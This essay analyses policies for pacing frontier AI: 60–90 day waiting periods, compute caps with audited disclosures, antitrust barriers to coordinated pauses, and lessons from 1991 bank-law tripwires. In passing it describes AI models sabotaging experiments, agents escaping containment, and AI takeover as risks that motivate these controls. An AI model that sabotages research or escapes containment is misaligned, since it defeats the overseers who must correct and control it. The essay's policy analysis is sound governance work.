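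A government would also have to decide whether to limit how much each lab may gain in a year or the highest level any lab may reach. If each lab may gain 10 points a year, followers can never catch up with the leader, so established companies might favor this rule to protect their position. A cap on the highest level would let followers close the gap, but the leader would lose the margin that might have let it be careful.

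### How much discretion a date leaves

Once a waiting period has begun, it leaves little to argue about compared with a speed limit or a safety gate. Three experts whose estimates of a model's risk differ a hundredfold will agree on when its 60 days are up. Westover fears pressure on assessors, but the end of the waiting period doesn't depend on a judgment of risk that pressure could influence. The rule also specifies when work can resume.

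A company under pressure to avoid the wait could still loosen the definitions. Someone has to decide whether a model is significantly better, whether a project is safety work, and which event starts the waiting period. In Anthropic's experiment, Anthropic makes these decisions, although outside evaluators can check the dates. Anthropic can also end the experiment, which Parekh notes the company doesn't regard as a permanent commitment.

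A fixed waiting period also ends on the same day whatever the tests find. If Northgate's testers catch the model sabotaging an experiment on day 40, a bare 60-day rule still lets the lab use it on day 61, while a harmless model has to wait just as long. Amodei's version addresses the first problem by letting the agency extend the wait, which makes the rule depend on judgment again. He doesn't mention letting the agency shorten it. A timid agency would therefore still leave the public with 60 days, but a hostile one could hold up a company indefinitely unless the law required it to give reasons and limited extensions.

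## Caps on the computing power spent on AI research

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The company can use the rest of its computing power to serve customers or do safety research. The cap directly limits experiments, whereas a waiting period lets a lab's chips keep running them with the help of an older model. This is one reason short waits cause so little delay.

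### Why compute is the proposed measure

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli thinks that the importance of compute in Anthropic's recent acceleration favors rules that restrict compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how compute affects the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, so does task length. The paper acknowledges that this result depends on a contestable assumption that rules out runaway progress from better methods alone.

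Compute is also easier to count than ideas or talent. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can measure how many operations chips perform per second, how much memory they have and how they are connected. Only a few companies have enough chips to matter, so there are few places to inspect.

### Thresholds for a single training run

Existing laws instead count the operations used to train one model, and mostly use the total to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. Neither number was a cap, because a lab could train a model with a hundred times as much compute if it met the resulting duties.

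A government could turn a training-compute threshold into a cap, but training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that laws with these thresholds are based on the assumption that capabilities come mainly from larger pretraining runs. Newer "reasoning" methods improve answers by using more computing each time someone uses the model. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could therefore outperform one trained with 2 × 10^25, even though only the second is above the European threshold. Caputo was writing when pretraining seemed to be running out of data, but the objection holds even if pretraining hasn't stalled, as long as other methods add capabilities that training compute doesn't reflect.

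A limit on large training runs also allows research to continue, so researchers keep finding better methods that go unused while the limit is in place. Lifland calls this stock of unused methods a "software overhang". A cap on all capabilities research would slow the discovery of those methods as well.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, and a separate cap on each training run in case companies evade the first. Below the hard cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their research compute. The hard cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misaligned models, and the tax is for those that grow gradually, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to.

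### How Dean and Larsen would count research compute

Dean and Larsen's November 2026 plan is the most detailed one for capping all capabilities research. Its first part is a system of accounts, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. The second part uses these accounts to move compute away from capabilities research.

The company begins by logging every workload on its chips. As Dean and Larsen describe it, each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. An entry for a research job also records the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, the log records which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the exchange will be used in training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

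AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs, counting any that serve both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The company separately estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks it hasn't started using.

Chips differ in power, so the company has to convert hours on each type into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion ratio can change the result. If Northgate does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers on 100,000 old ones, research takes 75% of its compute when a new chip counts as three old ones, but only 60% when it counts as one and a half. A company under a cap would prefer the lower ratio, and different kinds of work can justify different ratios. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish the ratios they use.

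The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully before signing them.

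Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% despite this incentive. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than its allowance.

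### What moving the compute would look like

The plan includes an example of one company's accounts before and after such a shift, using illustrative numbers rather than a real lab's.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed training | 2% | About 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
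| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer service that contributes to training also counts toward capabilities, so the cap reduces capabilities' share of computing power from 66% to about 20%. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, seven to misuse classifiers, and seven to safety and other research. The company would have about 2.7 times as much computing power for ordinary customer service, which it could sell. A cap would therefore cost the company less than leaving the chips idle, though it would probably have to lower its prices to sell that much more.

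Some people who are not mainly worried about safety like this part of the idea. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg drew attention to it by suggesting that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to inference (running finished models for users). David Sacks has made a similar case for spending more on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable. Leicht adds that cynics might note that Meta has been better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A company that is behind in research gives up less than a leading one when it promises to limit that research.

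It is not obvious that customers should receive most of the compute freed by a cap on AI research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a regulator that wants more safety research but limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. Taking the compute from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, while taking it from capabilities research does, which gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's baseline, if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers, and taking the most early on, cuts that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

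In Gan's model, most of the benefit comes from more safety research and very little from slowing capabilities. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it can't show what a much longer slowdown would achieve. It also depends on extra compute producing useful safety knowledge. If safety research mostly lacks good ideas or skilled people, more chips would help less, and extra time might help more.

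### The estimated one-year delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI models take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, so capabilities advance far faster than human researchers could manage. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

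The estimate depends on when the cap starts and how much research gets around it. In August, the AI Futures Project modeled a stricter cap that limited capabilities research to 5% of compute and started once AI had fully automated software engineering. The project assumed that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective cap was 10%. Under the same assumption, a 15% cap would effectively be 20%.

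Tadepalli's formula for software progress, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, helps show why a large cut in compute might not produce a longer delay. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 19% of compute leaves it with about 30% of its former compute. If labor stayed the same, software progress would continue at about 58% of its old pace, since 0.30^0.45 is about 0.58, and a year's progress would take about 21 months. But labor in the formula includes AI, which runs on the same capped compute. If labor fell in proportion, the pace would fall to 30%, and a year's progress would take about 40 months. The true figure is probably between 21 and 40 months, before counting the effect of smaller training runs.

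### Ways around a cap

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but says they also seem "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen worry most about labs evading a cap by mislabeling capabilities work or doing it on someone else's chips. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. For example, a manager whose project is on the border between safety and capabilities will tend to choose the label that leaves more room under the cap.

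The random sample of projects is one defense against false labels. If 10% of the compute that Northgate reports as non-capabilities work is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 will include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only 2% is mislabeled, the chance falls to about 45%. But with a new sample every two weeks, a mislabeled project would almost certainly appear within a few months. The reader still has to recognize it from the company's own description, which is harder than getting it into the sample.

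Much research serves both safety and capabilities, and under Dean and Larsen's definition it would count against the lab's capabilities allowance. Counting it this way closes a loophole but gives the lab a reason to avoid some useful safety research, or to pursue only the versions that don't help its products.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would require companies to spend a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research with this compute would be using its own resources to produce results its rivals could also use, so auditors would mainly have to check that it had published everything. However, companies may keep their best code out of these experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would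 therefore start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

A company could also get around a cap by using computing power that isn't counted as research. Northgate could serve millions of programmers, count the work as customer service, and then train its next model on the records. Or it could pay an outside company to generate training problems on that company's chips and send back the best ones. Dean and Larsen count customer service that feeds training as capabilities work, and want each disclosure to state that the company isn't using outside compute this way. The AI Futures Project would go further and have companies agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by AI outside the company.

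Auditors also need to know about all of a company's chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives outside estimates, with uncertainty ranges, of the compute that five leading labs use. Auditors could use such estimates to detect a large hidden cluster but not a small one. If the range for Northgate ran from 800,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents and Northgate reported 1 million, it could be hiding up to 400,000 without contradicting the estimate.

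The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government penalties, would be enough to enforce an American rule. An agreement between countries would need stronger checks, since a government could hide data centers or tamper with equipment. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reports in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools for these checks aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

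### Growth, efficiency and danger

A lab can also get around a percentage cap without cheating, by buying more chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of the lab's compute. If the lab's total compute tripled every year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 13 months, still at 19% of the total. Revenue from the extra customers could help pay for the chips. A cap on the absolute amount of compute would prevent this, but it would need adjusting for new companies and might protect whichever lab was largest when the rule began.

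Neither kind of cap stops methods from improving. If training became three times as efficient each year, 15% of a constant stock of chips would do as much after a year as 45% did at the start. Capping research compute should also slow this improvement, because finding better methods takes experiments, which is an advantage over limiting training runs alone. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, people could still find more efficient ways to run models, and companies could prepare training data in advance. It recommends measuring capabilities directly and lowering the share of compute allowed for research if progress is too fast.

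A more basic objection is that the share of compute spent on research is a poor measure of how dangerous the research is. If one lab catches its model sabotaging experiments and another has an excellent safety record, a 15% cap allows both the same share. The first lab needs to stop using that model, which the cap doesn't require. The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism and adds that a constant percentage cap provides most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. The project would rather have that time later, when the risk is greater and AI can help more with safety research.

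Applying a single percentage to every company also protects them from arbitrary treatment, because a government that wanted to punish one lab could do so more easily through case-by-case judgments of safety. An official could still take a bribe to ignore hidden research, but the accounts would make that easier to expose. Slowing down early also helps if labs can't yet protect their models from theft, because it leaves rivals less to steal.

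### Compute caps compared with waiting periods

Neither a compute cap nor a waiting period requires anyone to judge how dangerous a model is, but both require someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. A compute cap requires that decision for nearly all of a company's compute, since every job affects the shares, while a waiting period requires it only for jobs that use a new model. The dates of a waiting period are also easy to check, but auditors would need to account for all the chips under either policy.

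Outside models create a further problem for waiting periods. Northgate could keep its own new model out of research for 90 days while using a newer one that Eastmoor sells to the public. Auditors would have to check for this, and for research done outside the company with Northgate's own public model and then brought back in. A lab could also use outside help to get around a compute cap, but small violations of a cap matter less. A lab that uses 16% of its compute for AI research instead of 15% gains only slightly, while a single unrecorded copy of a new model could suggest an idea that changes the whole research program.

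Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, prefers to block the internal use of new models. In response, elifland and romeo judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods for such use, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, regardless of how much the models contribute to it. A waiting period has a larger effect later, when labs depend more on their newest models, and it may lead them to release models to the public before using them for research.

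The available estimates also favor a cap, at least over short waits. Dean and Larsen's estimate for a 15% cap is a year, while Lifland reported about two months for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The comparison is rough because the figures come from the same forecasting group and concern different milestones, and a nine-month wait would compare much better. Politics aside, elifland and romeo would use both policies. If they had to choose, they would push for whichever is more feasible, since they consider the choice close.

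### Who would choose the percentage

Disclosing how a lab spends its compute doesn't determine what the cap should be. A lab could comply fully with the disclosure rule by truthfully reporting every two weeks that it spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's website has a slider that lets readers choose a faster or slower pace. Their estimate of a year uses 15%, their example accounts come to about 20%, and Lifland mentions 10% as an illustration. None of these figures is derived from a measured level of acceptable risk.

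*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes requiring labs to spend a quarter of their compute on safety once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20% to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. The 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear disaster, which caused $700 billion in damage, with an AI-related hack that cost $3 billion to $6 billion when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles every 5 points, it would take about seven doublings, or 36 points, to reach the scale of the nuclear disaster. The threshold depends heavily on this doubling rule, which ptd calls heavily simplified and inaccurate. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the threshold would be about 241.

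Without a law, each company would choose its own percentage and could raise it when a rival got ahead. Dean and Larsen hope that verified accounts would at least let companies prove they were slowing down, and so encourage others to follow. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the federal government would enforce the shares and adjust them as it measured capabilities. Congress could write a percentage into law, but it would have trouble changing the number as quickly as models improve. An agency could change it faster, though someone would first have to choose a target for how fast capabilities should advance.

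## Does slowing down need an explicit government rule?

Safety gates, waiting periods and compute caps all require somebody to choose a number. Many people who want to slow down think the government has to choose it, because companies can't slow down reliably on their own. Their argument has four premises:

1. A company gains by putting off a halt, even one it sincerely promised.
2. Outsiders can't verify a company's private judgment that it is safe to continue.
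3. Competitors can't lawfully agree among themselves to slow down.
4. Only a government can bind every competitor.
5. Therefore slowing down needs a government rule with an explicit metric.

The premises would justify giving an official the power to stop every lab, but the official could use that power case by case, without a metric. The conclusion follows only if officials with that discretion would put off a halt much as companies do.

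### What companies gain by waiting

A company pays for its own halt, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a month's halt would cost Northgate, the invented lab, $200 million and prevent $2 billion in expected damage. If Northgate would bear 5% of that damage, halting would save it only $100 million. The halt would prevent expected damage worth ten times its cost, but Northgate would lose $100 million overall. The managers would face the same calculation a month later, so they could keep putting off the halt without ever deciding against it.

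OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026, so the first premise doesn't hold for every halt. A lab whose agents keep escaping has its own reasons to fix the problem. But those halts lasted only weeks, and other research continued. The premise is much stronger for a halt that would last a year and make a company lose its place in the market.

The second premise would be weaker if evaluators worked inside the labs, because they could check facts such as when a training run began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that the money to match the salary would probably come from people invested in Anthropic. Karpf adds that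 bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks only because the government requires it. He thinks Amodei's plan looks more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

A government could reduce this problem by paying the evaluators itself and barring them from jobs at the labs for some years. The evaluators would still need a threshold to report whether a lab had passed or failed. But a company could publish that threshold, so the second premise supports an explicit metric without showing that the government has to set it.

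### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

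Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any deal. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

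The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit. Felstead applies the law to several versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If the labs sign separate contracts with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they have a better defense than if they sign a formal agreement with each other, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. The features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help prove that an agreement exists.

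On September 12, 2026, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on pacing. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

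The case looks weak if it relies mainly on public statements, since welcoming an essay doesn't commit a company to any particular limit. But even a weak case can make companies cautious. If 10 million subscribers had each paid $240 and a court found that a slowdown had cut the service's value by 5%, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption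 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that no exemption is needed but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One respondent thought agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh harm to competition against safety. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance, because the major developers had shown that their incentives would not make them safe.

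The antitrust agencies have been slow to give guidance on collaboration between competitors. They have withdrawn their general guidelines and, in February 2026, opened an inquiry into new ones, according to the Mercatus Center. A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is plausible for sharing methods of containing agents, but an agreement on how fast to improve products is much harder to defend.

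Informal approval from officials probably wouldn't protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord would therefore offer weak protection if its signatories later agreed on a maximum pace. Felstead thinks a statute requiring labs to stop at stated capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The third premise therefore holds fairly well for a binding agreement to slow down, but not for safety cooperation in general.

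### Could a verified industry agreement do the work?

If Congress did grant a waiver, the labs could choose a common test and threshold, hire one auditor, and each deposit $1 billion that it would lose if it trained past the threshold. A court could enforce this contract. The labs could also update the test within weeks, much faster than Congress could amend a law.

But a lab that refused to join would gain the most from the others' restraint. If Eastmoor, Northgate's hypothetical rival, stayed out, Northgate would probably insist on a clause letting it leave once Eastmoor caught up. The agreement would then contain a lead condition, and the lead is hard to measure. Within one country, only a government can bind a company that refuses to join, so the fourth premise holds for domestic competitors.

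The members would also choose the threshold. They might set it so high that it never stopped anyone, or add requirements that only large companies could afford. One of the Chamber's respondents recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. A government could prevent this by approving the threshold and checking that newcomers could meet the requirements, but it would then be doing much of a regulator's work. An industry agreement therefore looks more useful as a temporary measure, or as a way to develop the tests, than as a replacement for a law.

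### Why officials might put off a halt too

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why governments often fail to carry out plans they sincerely announced. In one example, a government says it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain where nobody should build. But people know that once enough houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood, so they build there and the government then builds the dams. If the government could not change its decision, people would not build there and the dams would not be needed.

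Data centers could create the same problem. Suppose a law lets an agency halt training when models become "too dangerous". Northgate is considering a $20 billion data center that would bring in $30 billion if training continues and nothing if the agency halts it. Northgate will build if it thinks the chance that training continues is above two-thirds. Once every lab has built its data centers, a halt would waste the money and alarm lenders, so the agency becomes reluctant to order one, as the labs expected. If the law instead set a threshold that officials couldn't waive, Northgate would have to plan for it and might build less or prepare its safeguards earlier.

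This supplies the missing premise, but a legislature can also change its mind, so a fixed threshold is more credible than an official's promise only if it is harder to change.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow argues that a rule costs more to write, because somebody has to work out its content in advance, while a standard costs more each time somebody applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often. Suppose an AI rule costs $50 million to design and $100,000 to apply, while a standard costs $5 million to write and $1 million to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 50 decisions. If labs start 20 frontier training runs a year and each requires one decision, reaching 50 takes two and a half years, and the rule may be obsolete by then.

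On cost alone, a standard may therefore suit frontier AI better than a fixed rule. But courts usually decide what a standard requires after someone has acted, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Officials would instead have to apply the standard before each training run, while labs with billions of dollars at stake pressed them to approve. The stronger argument for a fixed rule is that it makes people believe a halt would happen.

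### The case against a fixed metric

Labs will try to stay under any threshold that would force them to stop, and they can do so without cheating. If the threshold is 60 research tasks, Northgate could hold its model at 59 and put its effort into dangerous abilities that the test doesn't cover. The score would then become a worse measure of the danger. Regulators could use several tests and keep some of them secret, but labs would then find it harder to predict when they would have to stop.

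Another objection is that the science of AI risk is too immature to justify any specific number. Waiting periods and compute caps avoid part of this problem because neither depends on an estimate of a model's risk. But American courts can strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency can't give good reasons for it. Congress has more freedom to choose a somewhat arbitrary number, but it is slower to correct a bad one.

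A threshold set too low may stop useful work, including safety research that needs strong models, while one set too high may make dangerous work look acceptable. A lab scoring 55 could tell investors and courts that it was within the legal limit, whereas without a limit it would have had to defend its own judgment. The law could make a high threshold less harmful by letting officials act below it and by not accepting compliance as a defense against a lawsuit.

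These objections are serious when applied to a single number that nobody can override, but weaker when applied to a law that makes a number the default and limits how officials may depart from it.

### Discretion inside fixed limits

A legislature could write into law the parts of a decision rule most exposed to pressure and leave the rest to an agency. For example, a statute could require every lab to stop using a model for AI research once the model reaches a threshold. The agency would choose the tests and set the threshold, up to a maximum set by the statute. It could order an earlier stop if it found another danger. To let a lab continue past the threshold, the agency would have to give written reasons and get a second agency's agreement, and the permission would expire after 90 days.

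Suppose Northgate's model then completes 64 tasks when the threshold is 60. Northgate has to stop unless the agency grants an exception, whereas under an open standard it could continue until the agency intervened. Political pressure could still lead to an exception, but someone would have to sign it and defend it again three months later.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, observe that the law often can't keep up with a fast-moving technology, and argue for doing much more to keep the government's options open. Congress could create the agency and have it start testing before choosing the threshold. But if labs expected Congress never to choose one, they would keep investing as though no halt were coming.

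### The bank law of 1991

American bank supervision shows how a similar compromise works in practice. In the 1980s, regulators had wide discretion over how to handle weak banks, and they generally preferred to deal with them informally. Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. In testimony on the same work, GAO said regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and proposed a "tripwire" system that would tie forceful action to specific signs of trouble.

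Congress created such a system in 1991, called prompt corrective action. It is based mainly on capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. The law sorts banks into five categories and requires stronger responses as capital falls. The thresholds below were in force in 2011 and come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The responses come from the U.S. Code.

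| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | None |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must take further action, such as making the bank sell shares or merge |
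| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank falls into a lower category if it fails any one of the measures, including a third ratio not in the table. For example, a bank with 9% on the first measure but 3.5% on the second is undercapitalized.

The law leaves regulators some discretion. They set most capital thresholds by regulation, but can't set the critical capital level below 2% of assets. After a hearing, they can treat a bank more strictly than its capital alone would require if they find it unsafe for other reasons. They can also choose an alternative to closing a critically undercapitalized bank if they document why it is better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. That decision expires after 90 days unless they renew it. If the bank is still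 critically undercapitalized about nine months after it first reached that level, it can stay open only if it meets strict conditions and the heads of the bank's regulator and the FDIC certify that it is viable. When a failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, an inspector general must investigate how regulators handled the bank.

### What happened in the financial crisis

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first severe test. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between the start of 2006 and September 2010.

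| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and no longer in trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the law was supposed to prevent or minimize such losses. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those from the 25 banks that failed without going through the process.

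GAO's main explanation was that capital usually falls only after problems with loans, earnings or management appear, and by the time it falls, the bank may be beyond saving. Nearly half of the 270 banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less when they failed. GAO found that other measures, including loan quality and access to cash, were important predictors of failure.

Regulators could have acted sooner. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list, for more than a year on average. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or fell below the capital thresholds. Regulators complied better with the steps they were required to take. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the internal watchdog of one of the regulators, reported that regulators had implemented the system appropriately, and attributed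 its limited effect to the sudden downturn and the system's reliance on capital.

The crisis therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about a metric. The fixed thresholds led regulators to act, but too late, and regulators often didn't use their discretion to act early. GAO recommended that they consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed wanted to modify the system.

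The record doesn't show that banks would have done as well without the law. Regulators told GAO that the law encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. A bank that raised capital in time to avoid the lower categories would not appear among the 569.

An AI rule should therefore rely on signs that appear before the danger does, and make the early responses mandatory. Counting agents' escapes would probably give warning too late, much as a bank's capital level does. Tracking how much AI is speeding up research might give earlier warning, though this is harder to measure.

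### Where the bank comparison fails

Unlike a bank, which reaches its threshold when it is weak, a lab would reach its threshold just after building its best product. It would have money for lawyers, and officials might want the model for the armed forces. The closest parallel may be the largest banks. Regulators used emergency powers to help some of them during the crisis because they feared what the banks' failure would do to the economy. A government that depended on three or four labs might find it equally hard to stop one.

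Bank regulators also have far more evidence for choosing a threshold. GAO could compare nearly 300 failed banks with similar banks that survived and see which measures had predicted failure. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can test a proposed threshold in this way.

Mistakes in banking are also easier to repair. The deposit insurance fund was more than $20 billion in deficit at the end of 2009, but insured depositors still got their money. No fund could reverse the loss of control of an AI system. Closing a bank also stops it from making more bad loans, but stopping a lab doesn't recover a model that somebody has already stolen.

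These differences make it harder to set the right threshold for AI and mostly strengthen the case for acting early. They don't give much reason to rely on officials' discretion, since officials would face more pressure and have less experience than bank regulators did.

### Who should decide, and whether to pause now

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the heads of AI companies should not decide how the industry regulates itself. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

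A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk, so Karpf's argument doesn't show that Amodei's measures are wrong. But it is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the threshold. Stronger FTC enforcement would give companies a reason to be careful, but it would not by itself establish when they should stop.

Others, such as Lifland, would pause now and negotiate with China, so they would need a metric only to decide when to resume.

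Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving the next step once it is safe enough "green-lighting". He thinks green-lighting would be especially hard between countries, because a joint body that evaluates models might need the participants to share their algorithms and other secrets. Countries could begin with a simple halt and work out the approvals later, but they would have to do so soon if they couldn't maintain the halt for long.

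Carlsmith also expects a halt to become harder to maintain as methods improve, because researching algorithms is much harder to detect than using large numbers of chips. Suppose inspectors miss a cluster of 10,000 chips, and better methods make each chip three times as useful every year. After two years the cluster can do what 90,000 chips could do at the start. An international pause would therefore need stricter inspection the longer it lasted. It could also concentrate power in whatever institution controlled AI development.

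### The case against slowing down

Some people oppose slowing down because it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this objection seriously but still favors pacing AI development. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 1,600. People who think the danger is real will usually consider this a small reduction. Those who think the danger is negligible, or that a year's delay would not reduce it, can reasonably reject the delay.

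A second objection is that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Speaking for himself rather than the agency, he said these companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still want suitably structured safety talks.

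This objection applies more strongly to a broad exemption than to a public rule. If a rule applied only to the most capable models, a new company could grow without complying until it reached the frontier. Lawmakers would mainly have to avoid limiting how much each company can improve per year, because such limits keep followers behind.

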